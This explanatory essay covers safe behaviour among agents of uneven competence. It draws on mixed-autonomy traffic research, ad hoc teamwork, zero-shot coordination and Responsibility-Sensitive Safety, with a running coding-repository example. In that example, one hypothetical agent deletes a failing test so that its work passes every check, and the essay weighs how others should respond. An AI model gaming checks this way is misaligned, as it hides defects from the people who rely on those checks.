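# Safe behaviour among agents of uneven competence: lessons from mixed traffic, ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

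## The problem, and the three fields that have studied it

When an AI agent shares an environment with other agents, human or artificial, its results depend partly on what the others do, and the others are rarely all equally competent. A mixed-capability population is a group whose members differ in competence and often cannot tell by how much. Motorway traffic is an example, since new drivers, tired drivers and automated cars all use the same lanes. The problem is how an agent should act in such a group without doing damage when it knows little about the others and cannot choose them. Most of the relevant research comes from three fields, none of which began with language models: traffic that mixes automated and human-driven cars, teams that form without preparation, and games with unfamiliar partners.

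Suppose a language-model agent (a large language model that acts through tools, over many steps, on someone's behalf) is fixing a bug in a payments library. The code is in a shared repository, an online store of a software project's files and their history. A second agent, from another maker and running on a small, cheap model, is writing tests for the same library. A third sorts incoming bug reports, and two human volunteers send in changes when they have time. All of them can propose changes to files the others rely on.

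This arrangement is already ordinary. Since February 2026, users of the code-hosting service GitHub have been able to assign an open pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) to agents from different makers, including GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *Pick your agent* suggests running several in parallel to get competing approaches. Users also choose the model behind each agent. GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* has listed both GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano as options for Codex, so two agents with the same name may differ considerably in ability. In October, GitHub made another tool generally available. According to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026), it lets developers automate coding agents inside any repository on the site, including those on free plans.

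Agents of different price tiers have also traded with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents haggled over real goods on behalf of the company's staff and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Such mixed groups may next work together in offices. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manager agent that splits a project into tasks and assigns them to human and AI workers according to skill. The paper lists coordination with teammates the manager has never worked with as one of four basic problems to solve.

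### Competence, goals and conventions

The agent repairing the payments bug lacks three kinds of information about everyone else in the repository: their goals, their competence and the conventions they follow. Competence is how reliably an agent achieves its goals. A convention is an arbitrary shared rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, that works only if others follow it too.

Now suppose the second agent deletes a failing test. It may run on a weak model that could not work out why the test failed and assumed it was obsolete. It may run on a strong model whose user asked for a version that passes every check by six o'clock, and deleting the test was the quickest way to produce one. Or it may be following a house rule of removing a broken test in one change and adding back a rewritten version in the next.

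The deletion looks the same in every case, but the right response depends on the reason for it. If the agent is weak, somebody should check the rest of its work. If it has been told to get a clean pass, checking solves little, because it will probably delete the next failing test too. The people responsible for the two agents then have to agree on what the project requires. If the deletion follows a house rule, restoring the test starts a needless dispute, and it would be better to ask or wait for the next change.

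Clashes of convention are especially easy to misread because they look like incompetence. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of language-model agents a maze to solve, with each agent seeing only part of the map, and found that models which did well alone often did worse together. In one exchange, the first agent gave positions as (row, column) and its partner read them as (column, row). The start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not expose the mismatch. The first agent had also misreported a cell, and its partner would have had a hard time telling that mistake from the clash of conventions.

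Makers can remove some of these clashes by agreement. In August 2026 several companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS, published a common format for add-ons that give an agent new skills and tools. A developer can now write an add-on once for every compatible agent, according to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026). But a packaging format does not determine who may delete a test. Davidson and colleagues doubt that agreed protocols can ever be enough, because nobody can write one in advance for every situation or enforce one on other people's agents.

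### Mixed-autonomy traffic

Mixed autonomy is traffic in which automated and human-driven vehicles share the road. *Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017) defined it as covering any share of automated vehicles between none and all. Earlier work had concentrated on the two extremes, where automated cars are either too few to affect the traffic around them or so many that the main problem is coordinating them. Wu and colleagues argued that the range in between, which the public will have to live through, was poorly understood.

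The basic variable is the penetration rate, the share of vehicles that are automated. The term can also describe the share of agents of any one controlled kind in a larger population. A typical study simulates a stretch of road, often a closed ring but sometimes a merge, a bottleneck or an intersection. It gives each driver a rule for speeding up and braking behind the car in front, replaces some drivers with automated ones, and measures the effect on traffic as a whole.

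That choice of measure distinguishes the field from the other two. Wu and colleagues scored their controllers by the average speed of all vehicles, automated or not. They had good reason not to use a skilled human driver as the benchmark, because ordinary human driving itself produces stop-and-go waves, which are jams that form without an accident or roadworks. Other studies measure how many cars get through, whether a small disturbance grows or dies out, and sometimes safety and environmental effects.

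The penetration rate, or share of automated cars, does not describe a mixed population very well on its own. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) cites earlier work in which the same share of automated cars gave a road different capacities depending on how the cars bunched together. In the paper's own simulations, based on recorded driving, automated cars following another vehicle were more likely than human-driven ones to amplify a slow disturbance under most of the conditions tested. So being automated does not necessarily make an agent more competent, on the road or elsewhere.

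Traffic research also doesn't assume that everyone shares a goal, since drivers have their own destinations. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) treats human drivers as selfish and warns that when automated cars are few, this selfishness may cancel out the benefits they are meant to bring. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a car has to guess what the driver ahead intends from movement, context and the rules of the road, and act on those uncertain guesses.

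### Ad hoc teamwork

Ad hoc teamwork is cooperation with teammates one has not met, trained with or agreed a plan with. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied an early version in robot soccer, where a single player joins a team of strangers with their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed the problem as a formal challenge to AI researchers. In their opening example, a cyclist falls in a park and a few strangers without a common language run over to help. Someone should call an ambulance and someone should check the cyclist's breathing, but the strangers don't know who has a phone or first aid training.

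An agent's best action depends on how its abilities compare with its teammates', and it has to find that out while working with them. A person with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor. A good footballer in a pick-up game tends to play in the centre among weaker players and may look for a supporting role among stronger ones.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the field. First, the agents have had no chance to coordinate beforehand. Second, the newcomer cannot reprogram its teammates, so it must work with weak ones as they are. Third, all the agents share a common objective, although individuals may have further aims that do not conflict with it. For example, a striker with a bonus for goals may dribble when a pass looks better, and can seem to be playing against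 the team.

Stone and colleagues proposed a substitution test to measure success. The evaluator draws a task from a set and, from a pool of potential teammates, a team that can do it to a minimum standard. The evaluator replaces one random member with the agent being tested, then repeats the task with a rival agent in the same place. After this has been done with many teams and tasks, the better teammate is the agent whose teams have the higher total score. An agent that is brilliant alone but gets in its teammates' way does badly because the test scores the whole team.

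The test uses a rather forgiving definition of competence, under which an agent qualifies if it belongs to some team whose expected score reaches the minimum. A player who never touches the ball would qualify if the rest of the team were good enough. This is a reasonable way to keep hopeless teams out of an experiment, but the acceptable teams can still include very weak members.

The assumption of a common objective fits the open world worst. Mirsky and colleagues' definition allows teammates to have different rewards, but Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) report in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* that the vast majority of existing work gives all agents the same reward. When goals differ, an agent can fail by cooperating too little, or by cooperating too much and pursuing a result that requires a partner who does not want it.

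### Zero-shot coordination

Zero-shot coordination means that independently developed agents cooperate on their first encounter, with no joint practice. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) asked which training method several firms should all adopt if they cannot coordinate the behaviour their agents will learn. The agents will later have to work together in situations nobody has foreseen, as automated cars from different manufacturers do.

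The problem comes from the usual method, self-play, in which an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. In cross-play, it meets partners that somebody else developed separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robots heading straight for each other. Copies that train together may learn to swerve to their own right, so they never collide. Copies from a separate training run may learn to swerve left, which works equally well. But when a right-swerving robot meets a left-swerving one, both move to the same side of the corridor and crash. If each training run picks a side at random, half of all meetings between robots from different runs end in a crash, even though no robot ever collided with a copy of itself.

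Researchers in this field therefore measure success by the cross-play score, and a large drop from self-play to cross-play indicates an arbitrary convention. Hu and colleagues' simplest case is a game with ten levers, in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Copies that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time. Two strangers choosing at random among those nine match one time in nine on average, for an expected score of 0.11, so both would do better to pull the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

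Researchers disagree somewhat about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat it as a special case in which every agent always receives the same reward. Hu and colleagues stress other differences. Their agents have no time to learn about a partner during the encounter, and they only have to work well with partners that were also designed to work with strangers. The lever game shows how much the partner's design matters. Treutlein and colleagues observe that an ad hoc teammate trained to work with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the nine levers, because those are the ones such agents pull, and pulling the 0.9 lever with them would earn nothing.

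Zero-shot coordination assumes a well-prepared partner, which is hard to grant in a mixed-capability population. The cheap model in the repository may have had no such preparation, and the human volunteers certainly have not. The field is still useful for studying convention separately from goals and skill, since its agents share one goal and can be excellent players by themselves. *OvercookedV2* (2025), a benchmark derived from a cooking video game, describes agents that learned to send messages by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. With a partner that had not learned the code, they stalled completely or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

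### What "safe" means here

An agent in such a population can harm others, as when a car hits a cyclist or a coding agent overwrites a colleague's work. It can also harm its own principal, the person or organisation it acts for, by overpaying for a snowboard or letting a faulty library be released. The shared system can also fail without any single agent appearing to make a mistake, as when a road jams or software stops running. Behaviour that is safe in one of these senses may well be unsafe in another.

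When an agent trades on behalf of its principal, the principal's interests conflict with other people's. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran a second experiment alongside the open one without telling the participants. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, in two of the four versions of the market each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, then the company's smallest model, instead of the much stronger Opus 4.5. People with the stronger model got objectively better outcomes. An agent that bargains as hard as it can serves its principal, but part of what it gains may come from someone whose agent is weaker. This gap matters little in the sale of a bag of ping-pong balls, but it would matter much more in a negotiation over rent or wages.

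On the road, the conflict is between protecting the individual car and keeping traffic moving. A car that brakes hard at every odd movement ahead protects its passengers, but it makes the car behind brake too, and with enough such cars the slowdown spreads backwards and becomes a jam. Traffic flow and stability can also conflict. In Lyu and colleagues' simulations, automated cars increased flow at medium and high speeds but made disturbances more likely to grow.

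In the repository, all three kinds of harm can depend on one decision. Restoring the deleted test protects the agent's principal from a bug in the payments library. It also undoes another party's work, and if the second agent has been told to remove whatever fails, the two may keep reversing each other's changes, leaving the project unusable until a person steps in. Leaving the test deleted avoids that conflict, but the bug may then go unnoticed until customers run into it.

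## Choosing a safe default before anything is known about the others

The agent in the repository has to respond to the deleted test before it can find out why the other agent deleted it. A driver who pulls in behind an unfamiliar car likewise has to choose how much room to leave without knowing whether the other driver is skilled, drunk or looking for a house number. Engineers of automated cars have worked out an unusually detailed answer. They assume a limit on what any driver could reasonably do in the next few seconds, and design the car to keep enough room to cope with anything within that limit.

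### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known version comes from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) begin by abandoning the goal of a car that never has an accident. A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and a rule against ever being in that position would make the car unusable.

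Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others. Drivers meet this duty by preparing for a reasonable worst case, since preparing for the worst imaginable one would make driving impossible. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, defines the reasonable worst case numerically. A car that follows it should never cause an accident, although it may still be in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to prove this because test driving could not provide enough evidence. To show a rate of one fatality per billion hours, testers would need to drive about 30 billion miles, and repeat them whenever the car's planning software changed.

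The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. The danger is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car needs a moment to react, and may even be speeding up during that moment. The smallest safe gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's, or zero if that comes out negative:

$$d_{\min} = \max\{0,\; D_r - D_f\}$$

The two stopping distances are

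$$D_r = \rho v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b}, \qquad D_f = \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

where

- $d_{\min}$ is the distance from the nose of the rear car to the tail of the front car;
- $D_r$ and $D_f$ are the distances the rear and front cars cover before they stop;
- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are their speeds at the start;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a$ is the most the rear car will accelerate during that time;
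- $b$ is the least it will brake afterwards;
- $B$ is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 21 metres before it starts to brake, reaching 22 m/s, and another 60.5 metres while braking, for a total of 81.5 metres. If it assumes the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and so stop in 25 metres, it must leave a gap of 56.5 metres. If it assumes the front car can brake at only 6 m/s², and so needs 33.3 metres to stop, a gap of 48.2 metres is enough. The cars' speeds and brakes are the same in both cases, so the difference of about eight metres comes entirely from what the rear car assumes about how hard the front car will brake.

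If the rear car assumes no limit on how hard the front car can brake, $D_f$ shrinks to zero and the gap grows to the full 81.5 metres. The rear car then treats every moving car as if it were parked. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic.

The agent's own ability matters at least as much, because a more competent agent can assume worse of strangers without needing a larger safety margin. If the rear car can rely on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap it needs behind a car that may brake at 8 falls from 56.5 metres to about 36.

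The formula assumes only that the car in front does not brake harder than the limit or roll backwards. Its driver may be a beginner who brakes hard for a plastic bag. This is useful when agents differ in ability, because the limit applies to what others do, so the rear car never has to estimate how good they are.

It does not extend to every situation. When two cars meet head-on in one lane, RSS relies on both braking. With the numbers above, each needs 81.5 metres, so they have to begin responding when they are 163 metres apart. The rule therefore depends on the competence of an unknown driver. If the oncoming driver never brakes, no distance is enough, since a stopped car can still be hit.

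Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the safe one, and the rear car must then carry out a proper response. After its response time, it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Braking is its fallback, the safe action an agent takes when it cannot tell what the others will do. The proof that this works goes step by step through time. A car that starts with a safe gap cannot hit the car in front without first entering a dangerous situation, and when it enters one, the formula still leaves enough room for the proper response. That response ends in a safe gap or at a standstill, and the argument starts over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS in a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and confirms that RSS prevents collisions in the direction of travel.

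On a road where all lanes are parallel, the car can also work out its duty towards each neighbour separately and obey the strictest one, without modelling how the neighbours affect each other. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that never conflict. If they had also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with a fast one behind it and a braking lorry ahead would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

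### Who decides what is reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the numbers, because they determine what every driver may assume about every other. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, took on part of that job with standard 2846. In an overview of the draft, IEEE (2022) defined reasonably foreseeable behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". A pedestrian on the pavement could leap sideways into the road, but human drivers do not plan for this each time they pass one, and the standard is meant to free automated cars from planning for it too.

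The draft listed the quantities that need a limit in each of seven common situations, such as following another road user, driving alongside one or approaching a junction with a blocked view. A car following another has to assume a maximum braking rate for the car ahead. A car beside a cyclist has to assume the cyclist's maximum sideways speed and acceleration, and longest response time. At junctions the draft accounted for road users who ignore the right of way, so a car that meets the standard cannot simply count on others to obey the law.

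The draft required a limit on the front car's braking but did not specify whether it should be 6 or 8 m/s². IEEE's review of 30 technical documents suggests why choosing such values is hard. Reported walking speeds on crossings averaged between 1.5 and 2 m/s, but one set of studies gave a maximum of 12.4 m/s for people running across at junctions. A car that assumed the maximum would have to expect every pedestrian at the kerb to run as fast as an elite sprinter. At the time, IEEE could find only two such assumptions in regulation. One was a German rule that lets an automated car assume the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which gives a gap of 61.5 metres in the example above. A later IEEE guide (2024) describes ways to choose values for a given setting and update them as the scene changes.

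More data would narrow the choice but probably not settle it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets RSS as obliging cars to avoid aggressive driving while permitting them to drive assertively, and argues that the line between the two depends on what a particular society accepts. Cutting into the same gap may seem rude in one city and acceptable in another.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have also approached the problem by asking what a good human driver would have managed. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h. It applies only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties to it.

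Its benchmark is a simulated "competent and careful" driver. In the simulation, another car cuts in, brakes suddenly or swerves out of the lane, revealing an obstacle. If the simulated driver avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable and the automated car must avoid it too.

The regulation describes two such drivers. The simpler one can only brake hard. It notices a car cutting in once that car has strayed more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, and reaches full braking of about 7.6 m/s² after a further 0.6. The other can also anticipate. It reacts in 0.75 seconds, brakes comfortably at up to 4 m/s² and in an emergency at up to 6, and assumes the other car may brake at 7. When both cars are doing 20 m/s, it eases off once the gap drops below about 40 metres and brakes at the full comfortable rate by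 about 22 metres.

The anticipating driver model came out of a dispute about what careful driving is. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), published through the European Commission's research centre, objected that the regulation's original models and RSS allowed only two reactions, doing nothing or braking fully. Defensive drivers slow down slightly and early, and so avoid many emergencies. When the researchers compared four models with real traffic data, the anticipating model was best at separating preventable from unpreventable situations, and anticipation greatly reduced the number of crashes that counted as unpreventable. The model then became part of the proposal to amend the regulation. The finding matters beyond motorways because it means an agent can become safer by acting sooner, without assuming that others will behave any worse.

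The regulation also limits this duty. For example, if an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and another car cuts in at 40 km/h, the automated car must avoid a collision when two conditions are met. It must have been able to see the other car's sideways movement for at least 0.72 seconds, and it must be more than about 0.81 seconds from reaching the other car when that car crosses the line. At those speeds, 0.81 seconds is a gap of about four and a half metres. If the other car cuts in closer than that, the automated car must still try to limit the harm, but it is not required to prevent the crash.

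Another clause sets a default for a driver the car cannot see. Before changing lanes, the car must check for traffic approaching from behind. If it detects none, it must plan as though a car were just beyond the range of its rear sensors, travelling at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower. The default therefore allows for a stranger who breaks the speed limit, but by no more than 30 km/h.

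Lane keeping on a motorway is easier than fully automated driving, for which a UN forum approved rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The principle is still that the system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) had reported of the January draft. One part of the package, UN Regulation 185, is still a draft. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, governments have six months to object, and the regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. The broader rules may not set new reaction times. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it and favours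 no particular method.

### When drivers leave the limits

Real drivers sometimes exceed the assumed limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, the proof fails and there may be an accident. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 48.2 metres, based on the front car braking at no more than 6 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8. The rear car then has 73.2 metres in which to stop, but on the formula's worst-case assumptions it needs 81.5, so it crashes. If it holds its speed during the one-second response, it needs only 70 metres and stops about three metres behind the front car. An overly cautious assumption can offset a mistaken one, but relying on this is unsafe.

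RSS answers the objection partly by assigning blame. Its rules give each car a proper response, and a car that fails to make it is responsible for what follows. No collisions occur if every car complies, so every collision involves at least one car that did not. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends this approach on the grounds that a car cannot avoid every situation in which others might hit it, and that trying would be pointless. It cites related methods that also disregard any behaviour for which the other driver would be solely responsible.

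Defining safety as not being at fault gives engineers a bounded problem and courts a way to decide cases. Avoiding fault is weaker as a safety argument, because passengers can still be injured in crashes that other drivers cause. It is weaker still when drivers vary in competence, because those most likely to break the car's assumptions about reasonable behaviour are often the least competent. A car that plans only for blameless behaviour from others is therefore least prepared for the drivers who need the most room.

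The more useful part of the answer is a duty to evade. If another driver fails to respond properly and the car can avoid the crash without causing another, it must. The car deliberately keeps its prediction simple and assumes that the other driver will keep accelerating or braking as they are now. It then looks for a manoeuvre that avoids a collision, brings it back to a safe distance and doesn't break its duties to any other car. If a neighbour drifts into its lane, for example, the car can slow down, or move over if that wouldn't put it in someone else's path. UN Regulation 157 contains the same duty.

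The duty does not protect a car that is boxed in. The remaining risk depends on how often drivers exceed the limits regulators choose, which only crash statistics can show.

### Where the limits come from

The firmest limits come from physics. Tyres can grip only so hard, and the German figure of 10 m/s², roughly the acceleration of gravity, is about the most an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. This limit applies equally to drunk drivers, learners and faulty software. UN Regulation 157 can therefore require a lane-keeping car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can, unless it has just cut in too close.

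Licensing sets a minimum level of skill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that people take their driving test on public roads because an examiner can't see how they deal with other road users anywhere else. For automated systems, an authority instead checks the manufacturer's documents and runs tests before it approves a type of vehicle. A licence is weak evidence of how good a driver is, but licensing makes some kinds of incompetence rare enough that other road users need not plan for them.

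Right-of-way rules reduce what a driver has to prepare for. A car on the main road need not slow down for every car that approaches a stop sign, although under RSS right of way is "given, not taken", and a driver who has it must still avoid a crash if possible. Drivers also get some warning of what another car will do, because it is large, takes time to cross a lane and usually signals first.

Liability gives people a reason to stay within the limits even when they could physically exceed them. Establishing liability takes evidence, and UN Regulation 157 provides for some of it. Each approved vehicle carries a mark that shows which country approved it, and an identification number links the approval to the software. A recorder stores data that help investigators work out whether the system or the human was driving. An authority can also withdraw its approval if production cars no longer match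 the type it tested.

### What software agents have instead

Software agents have no physical limit like tyre grip. An agent that can delete one file can usually delete ten thousand almost as quickly, so somebody has to limit it by setting permissions. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, find that many recent designs share the idea that agents are safer when the system enforces the limits than when they appear only in the instructions. Such controls are already in use. The owner of a repository can give an agent read-only access, or require a person's approval for any change to the main version of the code. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe similar approval checkpoints in the software that runs an agent.

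Drivers know roughly how hard an unfamiliar car can brake, but an agent often cannot see what an unfamiliar agent has permission to do. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can set every limit itself. In the second, several organisations share a platform and agree on its rules. The third is the open internet, where no central authority exists and an organisation can limit little besides its own agents. The payments library is an example of the second, because its owner controls who may change the code but not how outside agents work.

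Spending limits are common too. Companies that sell access to models let customers cap their monthly bill, and a principal can give an agent a payment card with a fixed balance. These caps protect the principal from a runaway agent, but they do little for the other side of a deal and do not stop the agent from agreeing to a bad price below the cap. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, goes further by having the buyer sign a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy. A seller can check the mandate only if both sides and their payment firms support the protocol.

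People can undo many actions in software, unlike on the road. Repositories keep their history, so anyone with access can restore the deleted test. Like a following distance, this leaves time to react after the other agent has done something unexpected. It also suggests that the agent that found the test missing could by default restore it in a separate copy of the project, run it there and tell the maintainers the result. That undoes nobody's work and still catches the bug if there is one. Agents can't rely on undoing an email, a payment or the release of a library that customers have already installed. Jing and colleagues warn that even inside a system of agents, rollback becomes much harder once harmful content has entered a memory that several agents share.

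Code repositories also have some right-of-way rules. By default, Git, the version-control system behind most repositories, rejects an agent's changes if someone else has updated the same branch in the meantime, until the agent has taken in the newer version. This prevents accidental overwriting but does not determine whose view should prevail when one agent wants a test and another does not.

AI agents mostly lack a licensing system that guarantees minimum competence. The nearest substitute is a published description of what an agent can do. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025, each agent offers a "card" that lists its skills and explains how to connect to it. Such cards are in use, but unlike a licence, a card is written by the agent's own provider, and no examiner has to confirm it. A flattering card may even do harm, since Jing and colleagues report that descriptions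 of tools and capabilities can bias a model's choices before it has seen any real output.

A test for agents would also be harder to design than a driving test. Someone who can drive in Leeds can generally drive in Bristol, but Reid and colleagues describe the abilities of language-model agents as jagged, meaning strong in some domains and weak in others. They add that small changes in wording can affect the results. An agent that passed a test in one kind of work might fall below the minimum standard in another, or fail the same task on a second attempt.

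Accounts and access keys show who is responsible for an agent, but not necessarily which model runs it, as with Codex on GitHub. A car's approval, by contrast, can be traced to particular software. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the missing pieces that other controls depend on, so a common identifier that a stranger could check is still only a proposal.

Liability for a software agent's actions falls on the people and companies behind it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That case involved one company, one chatbot and a written record. When several organisations' agents contribute to a failure, investigators first have to establish which agent, message and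 step caused it, which Jing and colleagues describe as a subject of current research. Until investigators can do this reliably, the threat of liability will restrain an unfamiliar agent's owner much less than it restrains a driver who can be traced by number plate.

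## Coordinating with a stranger at first contact

Keeping a safe distance works on a motorway partly because drivers mainly need to stay out of each other's way. Agents that share a task must also work together, often by sending signals that a partner may misread. If the agent in the payments repository renames a test to show that it is temporarily broken, the test-writing agent may take the odd name for clutter and delete the file again. Researchers have studied such first encounters since 2020, at first with agents trained to play games. Two studies of language models from November 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions, in large part because the researchers asked the models to do different things.

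### Why practising with copies goes wrong

Self-play gives an agent no reason to prefer one of several equally good habits, so small accidents early in training determine which one it learns, as with the robots that learned to swerve left or right. If an agent happens to wave slightly more often before letting its partner go, its copy does better by treating a wave as "go", which makes waving more useful still. The habit soon becomes a code, and further training never reveals that the code is arbitrary, because every partner the agent meets already knows it.

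The resulting losses can be very large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players share a small supply of hints, each identifying all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand, and score up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the leading self-play method of the time, varying the network design slightly. The agents averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

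Agents trained by self-play can still fail to coordinate with strangers. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put four agents on a small grid with four destinations, one for each. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with their copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs. There are 24 ways to divide four destinations among four agents, and agents from different runs had learned different ones. Kang and colleagues then added training partners that lost points for entering certain places, which gave those partners a range of habits. An agent trained alongside them scored 982 with its copies and 957 with agents from other runs.

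Training an agent with varied partners helps if the designer can produce roughly the range of habits that strangers will have. That is hard to guarantee in an open repository, so it matters what the agent can do without relying on any private conventions.

### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) answered that question with a game small enough to work out by hand. The two players, Alice and Bob, share one score. Alice sees an animal, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Bob sits behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice affects the score. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, or bail out, which ends the game and earns 1 point. If the game continues, Bob either guesses the animal or bails out for half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses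 10.

| Alice's move | Bob's response | Joint score |
|---|---|---|
| Bails out | None | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he can see | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the light | Reads it as Alice intended | 10 |
| Signals with the light | Reads it the other way round | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Bails out | 0.5 |

Two codes would each earn the full 10 points. "On" can mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse. Suppose Bob always acts on the light, and let $p$ be the chance that he uses the same code as Alice. Signalling is then worth

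$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

points on average. Removing the wall is worth a sure 5, so signalling is better only if $20p - 10 > 5$, which means $p > 0.75$. Alice has to be more than 75% confident that she and Bob share a convention. With a complete stranger she has no reason to go above 50%, and at 50% the signal is worth nothing on average.

The threshold depends on how many points are lost by being explicit. If removing the wall loses $c$ points, Alice should signal only when $p > 1 - c/20$. If $c = 1$, she would need to be more than 95% sure. A software agent is often in this position because it can usually write a plain comment ("I renamed this test because it is broken, please keep it") with little effort, so a clever hint would be worth using only if it were almost certain to work.

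Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of self-play agents on the game, and every agent looked perfect in training. When they mixed the pairs, about half of the new pairings scored +10 and the rest −10, depending on whether Alice and Bob came from runs that had learned the same code.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues published Other-Play, the earlier of two influential remedies, in 2020. It relies on a game's symmetries, the relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In Cat and Dog, for example, swapping the words "cat" and "dog" throughout gives the same game. An agent that plays well only if its partner labels things the same way is relying on a code.

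Self-play looks for the policy (a complete plan for what to do in each situation) with the highest score alongside its own copy. Other-Play changes the copy:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where

- $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy $\pi$;
- $J$ is their expected joint score;
- $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries;
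- $\phi$ is one symmetry drawn at random from that set, and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's part of the policy after the relabelling.

During training, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent at the start of every game. Each agent sees and acts in its own relabelled version, and the learning algorithm itself is unchanged. In Cat and Dog, if Alice signals "on" for cat, Bob reads it as cat half the time and as dog the other half, so the average score is zero. Removing the wall works under either labelling and scores 5 every time. Other-Play also results in agents choosing the 0.9 lever in the lever game, because it is the only lever that relabelling cannot swap with another.

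Hu and colleagues also proved that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better than to use it too. The proof assumes that neither designer can attach meaning to the labels.

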